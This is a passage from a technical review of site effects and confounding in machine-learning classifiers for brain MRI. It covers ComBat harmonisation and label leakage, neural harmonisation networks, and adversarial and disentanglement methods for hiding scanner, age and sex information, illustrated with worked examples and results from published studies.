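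A high AUC within each study means that the models had learned something other than how to recognise the study. The evidence that the groups were equal is weaker, because each comparison used only five test sets. When the ensemble for schizophrenia also used non-imaging data, the difference between studies had a p-value of 0.022 and an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.86, where 0.4 is conventionally considered large. Wang and colleagues could count this as "no bias" only because they set their threshold at 0.01.

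Their data also made a site shortcut of little use, because each study had contributed patients and controls in similar proportions. The counts in the paper imply that the best rule based on study alone would have a balanced accuracy of 55% for Alzheimer's disease, 52% for schizophrenia and 51% for autism. The autism data were 87% male, but an uneven sex ratio is not confounding in itself. The results therefore support pooling studies that each recruited both patients and controls, but provide little evidence about a pool like the two-hospital example.

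The tests also did not include a new site. Wang and colleagues split each study separately into training and test sets, so the models had trained on other people from every study in the test set. Using regional volumes also removed much of the scanner's effect on the data.

The same three authors and a colleague later tested transfer between groups more directly in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (Wang, Erus and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on one sex, age group or study and tested them on another. A neural network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in men had an AUC of 0.928 in women, compared with 0.942 for one trained on women. Age mattered much more. A network trained on people over 80 had an AUC of 0.825 in people under 65, compared with 0.935 for one trained on that group.

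Adding 10% of the target group's data to the training set, with suitable weights, raised the AUC for Alzheimer's disease above 0.95 in every group. These models also used cognitive test scores, which doctors rely on to diagnose dementia, so the figures overstate what the scans alone could achieve. The method also needs some people from the new group whose diagnosis is known. If a new hospital has scanned only patients, its 10% sample will have no controls, and a network could learn to treat that hospital's scanner as a sign of disease.

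## Harmonising scans and measurements

Researchers who cannot balance a pool by choosing or weighting its scans can try to harmonise the data instead, adjusting images or measurements so that scans from different sites become comparable. The most widely used method, ComBat, adjusts measurements such as FreeSurfer's volumes and thicknesses, while other methods alter the scan itself. ComBat comes from genetics, where it corrects for differences between batches of laboratory samples.

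### How ComBat works

ComBat uses a location-scale model, in which a site can shift the average of a measurement (its location) and stretch or squeeze its spread (its scale). In the notation of *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), measurement $v$ of person $j$ at site $i$ is

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + \mathbf{x}_{ij}^\top \boldsymbol\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

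Here $\alpha_v$ is a baseline shared by all sites, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ holds the person's covariates, such as age and sex, and $\boldsymbol\beta_v$ holds their effects. The site adds $\gamma_{iv}$ to the measurement and multiplies the random variation $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ by $\delta_{iv}$. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a regression to each measurement, subtract the part that the baseline and covariates explain, and divide by the remaining spread. All measurements are then on the same scale.
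2. Calculate the average and variance of these standardised values at each site.
3. Pull each site's estimates towards that site's average across all measurements.
4. Remove the estimated site effects and put the covariate effects back.

The third step is called shrinkage, and it protects against bad estimates at small sites. According to *Distributed Harmonization* (2024), ComBat assumes that a site's shifts follow a normal distribution across measurements and that its variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution. If the raw shift for one measurement is $\hat\gamma$, the site's average shift is $\bar\gamma$, the variance of its shifts is $\tau^2$, and the site scanned $n$ people, the shrunken shift is

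$$\gamma^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma + \delta^2\,\bar\gamma}{n\tau^2 + \delta^2}$$

Suppose one measurement at a site appears to be 0.6 standard deviations too high, while the site's average shift across measurements is 0.2. With $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and $\delta^2 = 1$, ComBat would use a shift of 0.31 if the site had scanned 10 people and 0.52 if it had scanned 100. As Wachinger and colleagues point out, ComBat treats a site's shifts as similar across measurements. If a scanner distorted only one region, shrinkage would leave part of that distortion in place.

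The harmonised value is

$$y^*_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \alpha_v - \mathbf{x}_{ij}^\top\boldsymbol\beta_v - \gamma^*_{iv}}{\delta^*_{iv}} + \alpha_v + \mathbf{x}_{ij}^\top\boldsymbol\beta_v$$

The last term restores the covariate effects, so researchers call these covariates "preserved". Wachinger and colleagues preserved sex, age and the square of age. ComBat therefore does not remove confounding by age or sex, and a classifier can still use both.

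Yang and colleagues describe several variants of ComBat. ComBat-GAM fits curves instead of straight lines to covariates such as age, ComBatLS also lets covariates affect the spread of the measurements, and CovBat corrects site differences in how measurements vary together.

### A correction where no scanner effect exists

Suppose the hippocampus averages 3.0 cm³ in patients and 3.5 cm³ in controls, and the scanners at two sites give identical measurements. Patients make up 80% of the people scanned at site A and 20% at site B. The average volume is then 3.1 cm³ at site A and 3.4 cm³ at site B, and the difference is entirely due to who was scanned.

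A researcher who doesn't know this might shift each site's measurements so that both sites average 3.25 cm³. ComBat's additive correction does roughly the same when diagnosis is not a covariate.

| | Before (cm³) | After centring (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, site A | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| Controls, site A | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| Patients, site B | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Controls, site B | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Difference between all controls and all patients | 0.50 | 0.32 |

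Centring removes more than a third of the true difference. For two equal sites with mirrored proportions like these, the fraction that remains is $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between site and diagnosis. Here $r$ is 0.6, so 64% remains. In the earlier two-hospital example $r$ is 0.8, so only 36% would remain. If site fully determined diagnosis, centring would remove the entire difference.

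The correction also creates a difference between sites. Two patients with identical brains now have measurements that differ by 0.30 cm³ if one was scanned at site A and the other at site B. If measurements within each group have a standard deviation of 0.4 cm³, a cutoff of 3.25 cm³ would classify 73% of people correctly before centring and 65% afterwards.

Preserving diagnosis as a covariate avoids this. The regression then estimates the difference between patients and controls within each site, which is 0.5 cm³ at both, and estimates no scanner effect. This depends on the overlap condition, since a site with only patients has no controls to compare them with.

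### How preserving the diagnosis leaks it

ComBat needs the covariates of every person whose measurements it adjusts. If diagnosis is one of them, the researcher has to supply the diagnosis of each test subject before the classifier predicts it. Rearranging the formula for the harmonised value shows where the diagnosis enters:

$$y^* = \frac{y - \gamma^*}{\delta^*} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\delta^*}\right)\left(\alpha + \mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\beta\right)$$

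The second term depends on the diagnosis unless $\delta^*$ is exactly 1, which an estimate almost never is. If $\delta^*$ is 1.1 at site A, for example, a hippocampus of 3.20 cm³ becomes 3.18 cm³ when the person is recorded as a patient and 3.23 cm³ when they are recorded as a control. The change is tiny, but ComBat makes a similar one to every measurement that differs between patients and controls, and a classifier can combine these changes.

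*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) classes this as target leakage and notes that it also makes the model impossible to deploy, because a clinic cannot enter a diagnosis it is using the model to find.

Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, measured the effect in 372 people from 11 scanners. When ComBat preserved the diagnosis, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.902 on 71 test scans. The best classifier without it, chosen by validation score, had an AUC of 0.550. They fitted the high-scoring version of ComBat to training scans only, so keeping test scans out of the fitting did not prevent the leak.

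A site shortcut cannot explain the 0.902, because patients and controls were spread fairly evenly across scanners. By the paper's counts, the best rule based on scanner alone would have a balanced accuracy of only about 56%. On one scanner, a classifier trained on that scanner's unharmonised data had a validation AUC of 0.486, while the one that used the leaked diagnoses had an AUC of 1.0.

Preserving differences associated with diagnosis during harmonisation is legitimate when the aim is to compare groups, because researchers already know each person's diagnosis and are not trying to predict it. *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences* compared 2,897 people with schizophrenia and 3,141 controls from 33 sites. ComBat made the group differences substantially more statistically significant than a standard meta-analysis did, and slightly more so than a mixed-effects model.

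### Leaving the diagnosis out

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, compared the alternatives on data where they controlled the link between site and label. For dementia and mild cognitive impairment, they took 100 patients and 10 controls from one ADNI site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. For age, they took healthy people from four studies that each covered a different age range. They used the ComBat-GAM version of the method.

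| Method | AUC, dementia or MCI | Average error, age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| Label not preserved | 0.64 | 15.9 |
| Label preserved, fitted to training scans | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| Label preserved, fitted to all scans | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 4.1 |

When ComBat was not given the label, it removed so much information about age that the model predicted the overall average for everyone. Giving it the label improved scores, but only by using the test subjects' labels. When Nieto and colleagues instead gave every site the same mix of labels, harmonisation neither helped nor harmed performance. All five methods had an AUC of 0.71 for dementia and errors of 6.0 to 6.3 years for age.

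PrettYharmonize is a harmonisation method that doesn't use the true labels of test subjects. It harmonises each test scan once for every possible diagnosis and makes a prediction from each version, then another model combines the predictions. On four simulated datasets where only site effects could predict the label, a random forest without harmonisation reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%, while PrettYharmonize reached 52% to 59%. On four datasets with a true signal, PrettYharmonize kept almost all of the accuracy.

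The results on real scans are weaker evidence, because the test scans had the same link between site and label as the training scans. Guessing the average age at each person's site would give an error of about 3.5 years, lower than that of any method in the table. Predicting dementia from site alone would give a balanced accuracy of 91%. PrettYharmonize solves the problem of leaked labels, but its score of 0.84 may still be partly due to site.

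### Leakage from removing a confounder

Researchers often use regression to remove a confounder such as age, keeping only the part of each measurement that the confounder does not explain. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this can add information about the confounder instead of removing it. As a worst case, they used the label itself as the confounder. They shuffled the features of a banking dataset so that the features could not predict the label, and a decision tree had an AUC of 0.48. After they regressed the label out of the shuffled features, the AUC rose to 0.99.

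Limited precision is one cause. Suppose a test score takes only whole numbers, and the regression subtracts 41.37 from each patient's score and 41.52 from each control's. A score of 45 becomes 3.63 in a patient and 3.48 in a control. The two groups now have the same average, but the decimals identify the group exactly. Skewed measurements can cause a similar problem.

Linear models cannot easily use such patterns, and logistic regression did worse after the correction, as it should. Random forests did better after it on 7 of 10 benchmark datasets. Confounders that were only partly correlated with the label caused apparent leakage on 5 of the 10. Researchers can test for leakage by shuffling the measurements, repeating the correction and checking whether the model still beats chance. ComBat also subtracts a different number at each site, so the same test is worth running when it is used.

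Fitting a correction to all the scans before splitting them leaks information from the test set into training, even if the correction doesn't use the diagnosis. More (2024), in *Building confound-free and generalizable machine learning workflows with neuroimaging data*, found that regression fitted within cross-validation gave a better estimate of performance on new data than regression fitted to the whole dataset. *Combining MRI and clinical data to detect high relapse risk* similarly used ComBat to estimate site effects from the training scans and correct the test scans with those estimates.

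This works only if every site in the test set also contributed training scans. ComBat has no estimate of $\gamma$ or $\delta$ for a new scanner, so a hospital that wants to use the model must first supply some of its own scans. Saqib and Horovitz required at least 10 patients and 10 controls per scanner, and found that results varied widely when they included a scanner with few scans.

### Site effects that survive the correction

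ComBat adjusts each measurement's average and spread, but sites can differ in other ways. For example, the thicknesses of two regions might rise and fall together at one site but not at another. Even if both sites have the same averages and spreads, a non-linear classifier could get some information about the site from the two thicknesses together. Solanes, Gosling and colleagues (2023) note that ComBat and similar methods cannot remove complex effects of this kind, including interactions between regions.

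In *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies*, Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021) removed site effects from both the training and test sets in simulated and real MRI data. The accuracy was still inflated, or occasionally too low, unless they also controlled for site when calculating it. Their software, *multisite.accuracy*, can do this by including site as a covariate or by estimating accuracy at each site and combining the results in a meta-analysis.

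The hippocampus example shows how accuracy can come out too low. Centring made a single cutoff less accurate, but the AUC within each site stayed at 0.81 because every measurement at a site shifted by the same amount.

### The ENIGMA depression benchmark

ENIGMA is an international consortium that pools brain measurements from many institutions. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) used ENIGMA data on 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 controls from 30 cohorts, with 152 FreeSurfer measurements per person. The team expected ComBat to improve classification. They fitted it to the training data only and preserved the effects of age, sex and the volume inside the skull, but not those of diagnosis.

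The table shows the balanced accuracy of a non-linear support vector machine, the best of eight classifiers on the mixed cohorts without ComBat.

| Test set | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the training cohorts | 63.9% | 52.5% |
| Cohorts left out of training | 51.3% | 51.5% |

The cohorts had very different proportions of patients. Four contained no controls, while three quarters of the people in the largest were controls. By the paper's counts, the best rule for predicting who was a patient from cohort alone would have a balanced accuracy of 67%, higher than any of the classifiers.

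Accuracy may have dropped to 52.5% because ComBat removed a shortcut, or because it removed real signs of depression, as centring did in the hippocampus example. Three results that did not involve ComBat support the shortcut explanation. Accuracy was near chance on cohorts left out of training. Accuracy fell from 61% to 53% when Belov and colleagues gave every cohort equal numbers of patients and controls. Classifiers trained and tested within a single large cohort scored only 50% to 55%.

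Belov and colleagues acknowledge that ComBat may still have removed a weak signal. But even without ComBat, these classifiers could hardly find any useful sign of depression that the measurements may contain. ComBat-GAM and CovBat did not improve accuracy on unseen cohorts either.

Without ComBat, classifiers separated patients taking antidepressants from controls with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 56.4% for patients not taking them. With ComBat, the figures were 53.4% and 52.9%. The shortcut could easily have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that medication, or the more severe illness it often indicates, causes differences visible in brain scans.

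### Neural networks that harmonise

Neural networks can correct more complicated differences than ComBat can. In one common design, the conditional variational autoencoder (cVAE), an encoder compresses a person's data into a short code, and training tries to remove all trace of site from that code. A decoder then rebuilds the data from the code and a site label. Changing the label gives an estimate of what another site would have measured. Image-level methods apply similar ideas to whole scans. Adjusting brightness is not enough, since Souza and colleagues could still identify the site with 85% accuracy after histogram matching.

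Most of these networks try to make the data from different sites look alike without considering who was scanned. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepResBat*, used an existing theorem to explain why this can be harmful. For two sites $S$ and $T$, the error rates $\epsilon$ of any classifier satisfy

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(Y_S, Y_T) - D(Z_S, Z_T)\right]^2$$

where $D(Y_S, Y_T)$ measures how much the mix of diagnoses differs between the sites, and $D(Z_S, Z_T)$ how much the harmonised data differ. Both are zero when the sites match. If harmonisation makes the data identical while the diagnoses still differ, some errors are unavoidable.

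Applying the earlier counting argument about age to the hippocampus example gives an even stricter limit. If harmonisation made the two sites indistinguishable, a classifier would flag the same share of people at each site and misclassify at least 60 of every 200 people, however clear the disease was in the original scans.

An and colleagues therefore built two networks that account for covariates. DeepResBat follows ComBat's plan. It removes covariate effects with regression trees, uses a cVAE to remove site differences from what is left, and adds the covariate effects back. The other network, coVAE, gives the covariates directly to the decoder along with the site.

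DeepResBat and coVAE were tested on brain volumes from 2,787 people in ADNI, an Australian study and a Singaporean study. For the test sets, people from different studies were matched on age, sex, diagnosis and cognitive score, so that differences between studies should mostly reflect measurement. Both methods removed study differences better than ComBat, CovBat and an ordinary cVAE, and strengthened the associations between brain volumes and the covariates.

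Some of the improvement with coVAE was false. When An and colleagues shuffled the covariates between people, so that no true association with the brain remained, coVAE's output still contained associations. This is probably because its decoder receives the covariates and can add their effects to the volumes it produces. DeepResBat largely avoided the problem. Researchers often treat stronger biological associations as a sign of successful harmonisation, but a method that introduces false associations would also pass that test.

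If diagnosis is one of DeepResBat's covariates, the user has to supply it for each new person, as with ComBat.

### Harmonising whole maps

ComBat estimates site effects separately for each point in an image, even though neighbouring points tend to have similar errors. *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, 2026) introduces Tensor-ComBat, which models the spatial pattern of the scanner's effect, and tests it on cortical thickness maps from 2,108 ADNI scans at 58 sites.

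Average thickness, adjusted for covariates, differed significantly between scanners at 92% of voxels in the original maps. ComBat and Tensor-ComBat each reduced this to less than 0.5%. Tensor-ComBat did slightly better on other measures. Its maps differed 7% less between pairs of scanners than ComBat's, but only when it processed the brain slice by slice. The fully three-dimensional version and the versions designed for repeated scans were not significantly better than ComBat on this measure.

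Reinhardt and colleagues also judged harmonisation by how well the maps predicted diagnosis and cognitive scores. But they had included diagnosis as a covariate, which can leak information about diagnosis into the maps. Such a leak may also have improved the predictions of cognitive scores, which were not covariates but are closely related to diagnosis.

### Using healthy controls to calibrate a site

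Researchers can avoid needing test labels by estimating the scanner's effect from healthy people only. In the hippocampus example, controls average 3.5 cm³ at both sites, so this method would correctly make no adjustment. Normative models use this approach, adjusting their predicted range for healthy people to a new scanner with data from local controls.

Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, tested how much the choice of controls matters. They calibrated a model of cortical thickness for patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, all scanned on one machine, then measured how far the patients differed from controls in each region. They repeated this with unsuitable controls and compared the results.

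| Controls used for calibration | Correlation with results from suitable controls | Average difference in effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sex ratio | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Wrong age group | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Wrong scanner and protocol | −0.09 | 0.66 |

Controls of the wrong age or sex caused limited error, because the model had already learned the effects of age and sex from a large healthy population. Controls from another scanner produced a regional pattern of disease unrelated to the correct one. The average difference was 0.66 standard deviations, which is larger than many true effects of brain disorders.

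The number of controls also matters. Alyas and colleagues compared their estimates for one region with the range reported by a large epilepsy study. Fewer than 30% of estimates fell in that range with 10 controls, and about half did with 30 controls. A hospital that has scanned only patients cannot use this method.

### Cues created by preprocessing

Preparing scans for analysis can also introduce new cues. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied the common step of removing everything outside the brain. They trained the same network on several versions of 990 ADNI scans from patients and 990 from controls, matched on age and sex and all from 3-tesla scanners. In some versions, they made every voxel black or white depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold, which removed the contrast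 between grey and white matter.

| Images | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about 10 points, and removing nearly all the contrast afterwards lowered it by at most 4. Heat maps also highlighted the edge of the brain that skull-stripping had exposed. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on this outline as a shortcut, rather than on changes within the tissue.

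The experiment shows that shape is enough to reach this accuracy, but not that shape is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and widens its grooves, so the outline contains real signs of disease, and removing the skull may make them easier to find. The outline would be a shortcut if its link with the diagnosis depended on how the software drew the boundary. This could happen in a pooled dataset, because skull-stripping software relies on image contrast and may remove slightly more or less tissue on different scanners. If one scanner was used mostly for patients, its error would become a cue for the disease.

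## Training a network to hide metadata

Researchers can use adversarial training instead of harmonising scans before training. This method penalises a network when its internal features can be used to predict the scan site or the person's age or sex.

### The training loop

The network has three parts. An encoder turns each scan into features, and two small sets of layers, called heads, make predictions from those features. One head predicts the label and the other predicts the metadata. CF-Net, the "confounder-free" network that Zhao and colleagues used in the HIV study described earlier, repeats three steps throughout training:

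1. Update the encoder and the label head so that they predict the diagnosis better.
2. Freeze the encoder, and update the metadata head so that it predicts age better.
3. Freeze the metadata head, and update the encoder so that the head predicts age worse.

If $c$ is the true metadata value and $\hat c$ is the metadata head's prediction, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, label head}}\ \max_{\text{metadata head}}\ \left[L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\text{corr}^2(c, \hat c)\right]$$

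The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors hiding the metadata over predicting the label accurately. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If it is very large, the encoder can best meet the training objective by producing features that contain almost no information about anything. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.

The squared correlation comes from BR-Net, an earlier network described in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*. Rewarding the encoder for increasing the error in predicted age would let it succeed by making every prediction 50 years too high, while its features still ranked people perfectly by age. Adding 50 years to every prediction does not change the correlation, so it would not reduce BR-Net's penalty.

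Categories such as scanner have a similar problem. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, tried a common design that reverses the metadata head's training signal before it reaches the encoder. With two datasets, the head ended up only 7.2% accurate. A head that is wrong 93% of the time still gives the dataset away, because anyone could reverse its answers. They therefore used a "confusion loss", which is lowest when the head gives all $N$ scanners the same probability:

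$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n$$

### Why complete independence removes disease signal

In the two-hospital example, the disease sign is visible in 70% of patients and 30% of controls. Because most patients are at hospital A, the sign is visible in 66% of people there and 34% of those at hospital B. A metadata head that received only this sign could identify the hospital for 66% of people, although the sign has nothing to do with the scanner. The penalty would therefore push the encoder to discard a real sign of disease.

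The encoder could instead use the scanner's mark to offset the sign, so that features had the same distribution at both hospitals. But two controls with identical brains would then get different features if they were scanned at different hospitals, much as centring gave identical brains different measurements in the hippocampus example. When there are two diagnoses and diagnosis is associated with hospital, features that are independent of hospital both in the whole pool and within each diagnosis cannot contain any information about diagnosis.

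CF-Net keeps only the second requirement. It trains the metadata head only on a subset in which label and metadata are unrelated, such as the controls. In the two-hospital example, 30% of controls at each hospital have the disease sign, so the sign does not help the metadata head predict the hospital, and the encoder can keep it. The scanner's mark still differs between controls at the two hospitals, so the penalty still applies to it.

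This works only if both hospitals scanned controls. It also assumes that the confounder affects patients' and controls' scans in much the same way, because the penalty does not cover traces of metadata that appear only in patients' scans.

### CF-Net on brain MRI

HIV speeds up brain ageing, so Zhao and colleagues trained the metadata head only on controls, to capture normal ageing. The table divides the age-matched patients and controls from the earlier comparison at 50.4 years:

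| | Plain network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, younger people | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, older people | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Patients detected, younger people | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Patients detected, older people | 65.7% | 76.4% |

The improvement was statistically significant among younger people but not among older ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained a new metadata head on each trained network's features. Among controls, the head's age predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with true age when it used the plain network's features, but only 0.12 when it used CF-Net's.

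Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. In the BR-Net experiments on the same people, a network trained to predict age as well as diagnosis had the same balanced accuracy as BR-Net, 74.2%, but the squared distance correlation (dcor²) between its features and age was 0.47, compared with 0.05 for BR-Net. An adversarial network that used squared error as its penalty had a balanced accuracy of only 64.8%, and its dcor² of 0.22 was about the same as the plain network's 0.21.

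In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted the sex of 674 people aged 12 to 21. The confounder was puberty, which was further advanced in the girls. The metadata head could be trained on either sex alone, so the team tried boys only, girls only, and everyone. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Metadata head trained on | All participants | Matched on puberty | Early puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
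| No metadata head | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

Training the metadata head on everyone lowered accuracy even in the matched group, which is consistent with the argument about independence. Zhao and colleagues think training it on boys worked better than training it on girls because the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few girls had low scores. This is plausible, but they had no rule for choosing the subset in advance. The p-value of 0.039 for the gain in early puberty is also weak evidence because it comes from the best of three versions.

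### Unlearning the scanner

Dinsdale and colleagues tested their method on predicting age and outlining brain tissues. Both tasks show whether a network can lose scanner information and remain useful, though neither is diagnosis. For age prediction, they trained on 5,508 people from UK Biobank, 813 scans from OASIS and 452 people from Whitehall II, a British study of ageing.

| Training | Scanner identified (chance 33%) | Age error, UK Biobank (years) | Age error, OASIS (years) | Age error, Whitehall II (years) |
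|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 |
| Equal weight for each dataset | 98% | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 |
| Equal weight and unlearning | 34% | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 |

Unlearning reduced the accuracy of scanner identification almost to chance without making the age predictions worse. Most of the improvement on the two smaller datasets came from weighting the datasets equally rather than from unlearning. On data from the 16 ABIDE scanners, unlearning reduced scanner identification accuracy from 55.9% to 6.4% (chance is 6.25%), even though some sites had as few as 27 training scans.

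Bhat and colleagues object that adversarial domain adaptation needs scans from the target scanner during training, so it does not naturally extend to scanners that appear later. Dinsdale and colleagues tested unlearning on datasets not used in training, with mixed results. Compared with equal weighting alone, unlearning lowered the error on UK Biobank from 4.56 to 3.38 years when they trained on OASIS and Whitehall II. The error fell only from 4.19 to 4.07 years when OASIS was the unseen dataset, and rose from 4.56 to 4.60 years when Whitehall II was.

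Dinsdale and colleagues also created confounded training sets by selecting people so that the ages in UK Biobank and OASIS overlapped only slightly. With a 10-year overlap, ordinary training gave errors of 9.7 years on UK Biobank and 13.6 on OASIS. Unlearning the scanner on everyone reduced these to 4.2 and 4.3, and unlearning it only on people in the overlapping age range reduced them to 3.9 and 4.0. They suggest unlearning the scanner only on healthy controls when most patients come from one scanner, but they did not test this.

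Training failed when the goals conflicted more strongly. When 80% of the younger people were women and 80% of the older people were men, trying to unlearn sex on everyone made the losses explode after about five passes through the data. Unlearning it on a balanced subset worked, and reduced the accuracy of sex identification from 95% to 54%.

The position of the metadata head matters too. Dinsdale and colleagues' network for outlining tissues had connections that skipped its middle layers. When they attached the metadata head in the middle, a classifier could still identify the scanner from the final features with 100% accuracy. Attaching it near the end reduced the accuracy to 51% without making the outlines worse.

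Researchers have since built unlearning into other tools. *Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details*, for example, describes an image-generating network with an unlearning step to remove traces of the original dataset.

### Eleven confounders in hospital scans

Each added confounder makes these methods more complex. Dinsdale and colleagues needed two more loss functions for every extra confounder, and CF-Net would need another metadata head or output. Leming, Das and Im (2023) report in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* that early attempts to extend CF-Net to several confounders often ended in mode collapse, a common failure in which an adversarial network produces nearly the same output whatever the input.

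MUCRAN has a single head that predicts the diagnosis and 11 other variables, including age, sex, marital status, repetition time and other scan settings. One step trains this head on the true values. The next trains the encoder on the true diagnosis but with the same false metadata for everyone, which rewards features that lead the head to predict the same metadata for every person. Adding a confounder therefore requires another output but not another head. Several deeper encoders failed to converge or performed worse than a simple one.

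Leming and colleagues trained MUCRAN on 17,076 scans made at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019, and tested it on later scans from the same hospital and on scans from other hospitals. They identified Alzheimer's disease mainly from prescriptions, which are an imperfect guide to diagnosis. They trained ten copies of the network and averaged their predictions. They also calculated accuracy on only the scans where the averaged prediction was at least 90% certain. The table shows accuracy for people aged 55 and over, with patients and controls matched on age.

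| | MUCRAN | Same network, diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 57.9% of 3,948 | 57.9% of 3,948 |
| Scans with a confident prediction | 79.2% of 706 | 68.4% of 1,238 |

Hiding the metadata did not improve accuracy on the full set of scans. MUCRAN's 10.8-point advantage appeared only after the researchers excluded 82% of its scans and 69% of the other network's. MUCRAN may have been better at recognising which scans it could classify, but the comparison does not establish this, because a stricter cutoff might also have raised the other network's accuracy. A fairer test would compare each network's 706 most confident predictions.

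### Assigning metadata to separate features

Disentanglement gives the metadata a place of their own. The encoder produces two groups of features, $z_1$ for the label and $z_2$ for the metadata, and each group has its own head. Training helps both heads to predict accurately, but penalises any statistical dependence $D$ between the groups:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{metadata}}\right) + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

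Only $z_1$ contributes to the diagnosis. Abe, Muraki and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition of interpretable domain information during brain MR image harmonization*, combined this idea with adversarial training for brain MRI. Their network rebuilds each scan as the sum of two images, one from each group of features, so researchers can inspect what it attributes to the scanner. The network classified disease at least as well as earlier methods.

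*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) made a larger comparison, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans but no brain MRI. The confounder was line thickness for the digits, sex for the X-rays and an artificial image filter for the retinal scans. In training, 95% of images followed the same pattern linking the confounder to the label, such as one sex having fluid around the lungs and the other not having it. The main test reversed this pattern. The table shows the AUC on that test and how often a simple classifier could identify the confounder from the features meant for diagnosis (chance is 50%).

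| Method | X-ray AUC | Sex identified | Retinal AUC | Filter identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
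| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

The last three rows are disentanglement methods, named after the measure of dependence they use. Müller and Berens found that distance correlation with rebalancing, which means showing the network the rare combinations more often, was the most consistent method across the three datasets. Mutual information was almost as good without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes.

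On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the gain in AUC. Adding disentanglement raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.85, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. It had a clearer effect on the features, making sex much harder to identify from them.

Distance correlation probably did poorly alone because the label and confounder had a correlation of about 0.9 in the training data, so two groups of features that predicted them accurately could not be independent. CF-Net avoids this conflict between accuracy and independence, and rebalancing removes it by removing the association between label and confounder.

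The benefits also depended on how strong the confounding was. For the digits, no method helped much until at least 85% of the training images followed the pattern, and for the retinal scans the gains appeared at around 90%. For the X-rays, some methods helped at 70% to 85%. A brain MRI pool with milder confounding might therefore gain little.

### Information the metadata head misses

A network's features can still contain metadata when its metadata head performs at chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify Twitter messages while hiding the writer's race, gender or age. In one experiment, the adversarial head identified race with 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the finished features, reached 56.0%, and in another experiment it reached 63.1%. Weights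 above 5 on the adversarial penalty made training on the main task extremely unstable, so increasing the weight was not a simple solution.

Part of the reason is that the encoder only has to make the current head predict badly, while the head has to keep adjusting to changing features. BR-Net's guarantee requires much more. No function of the features can correlate with the true metadata, and a small head can learn only some of those functions. Even then, the guarantee covers only averages, so the features could still reveal whether a person's age was close to the average or far from it.

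The training loss can also be lower when the encoder keeps some metadata. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses the case where metadata and label agree on the examples that are hardest to classify. Keeping some metadata makes those examples easier to classify, which can reduce the label loss by more than it raises the adversarial penalty.

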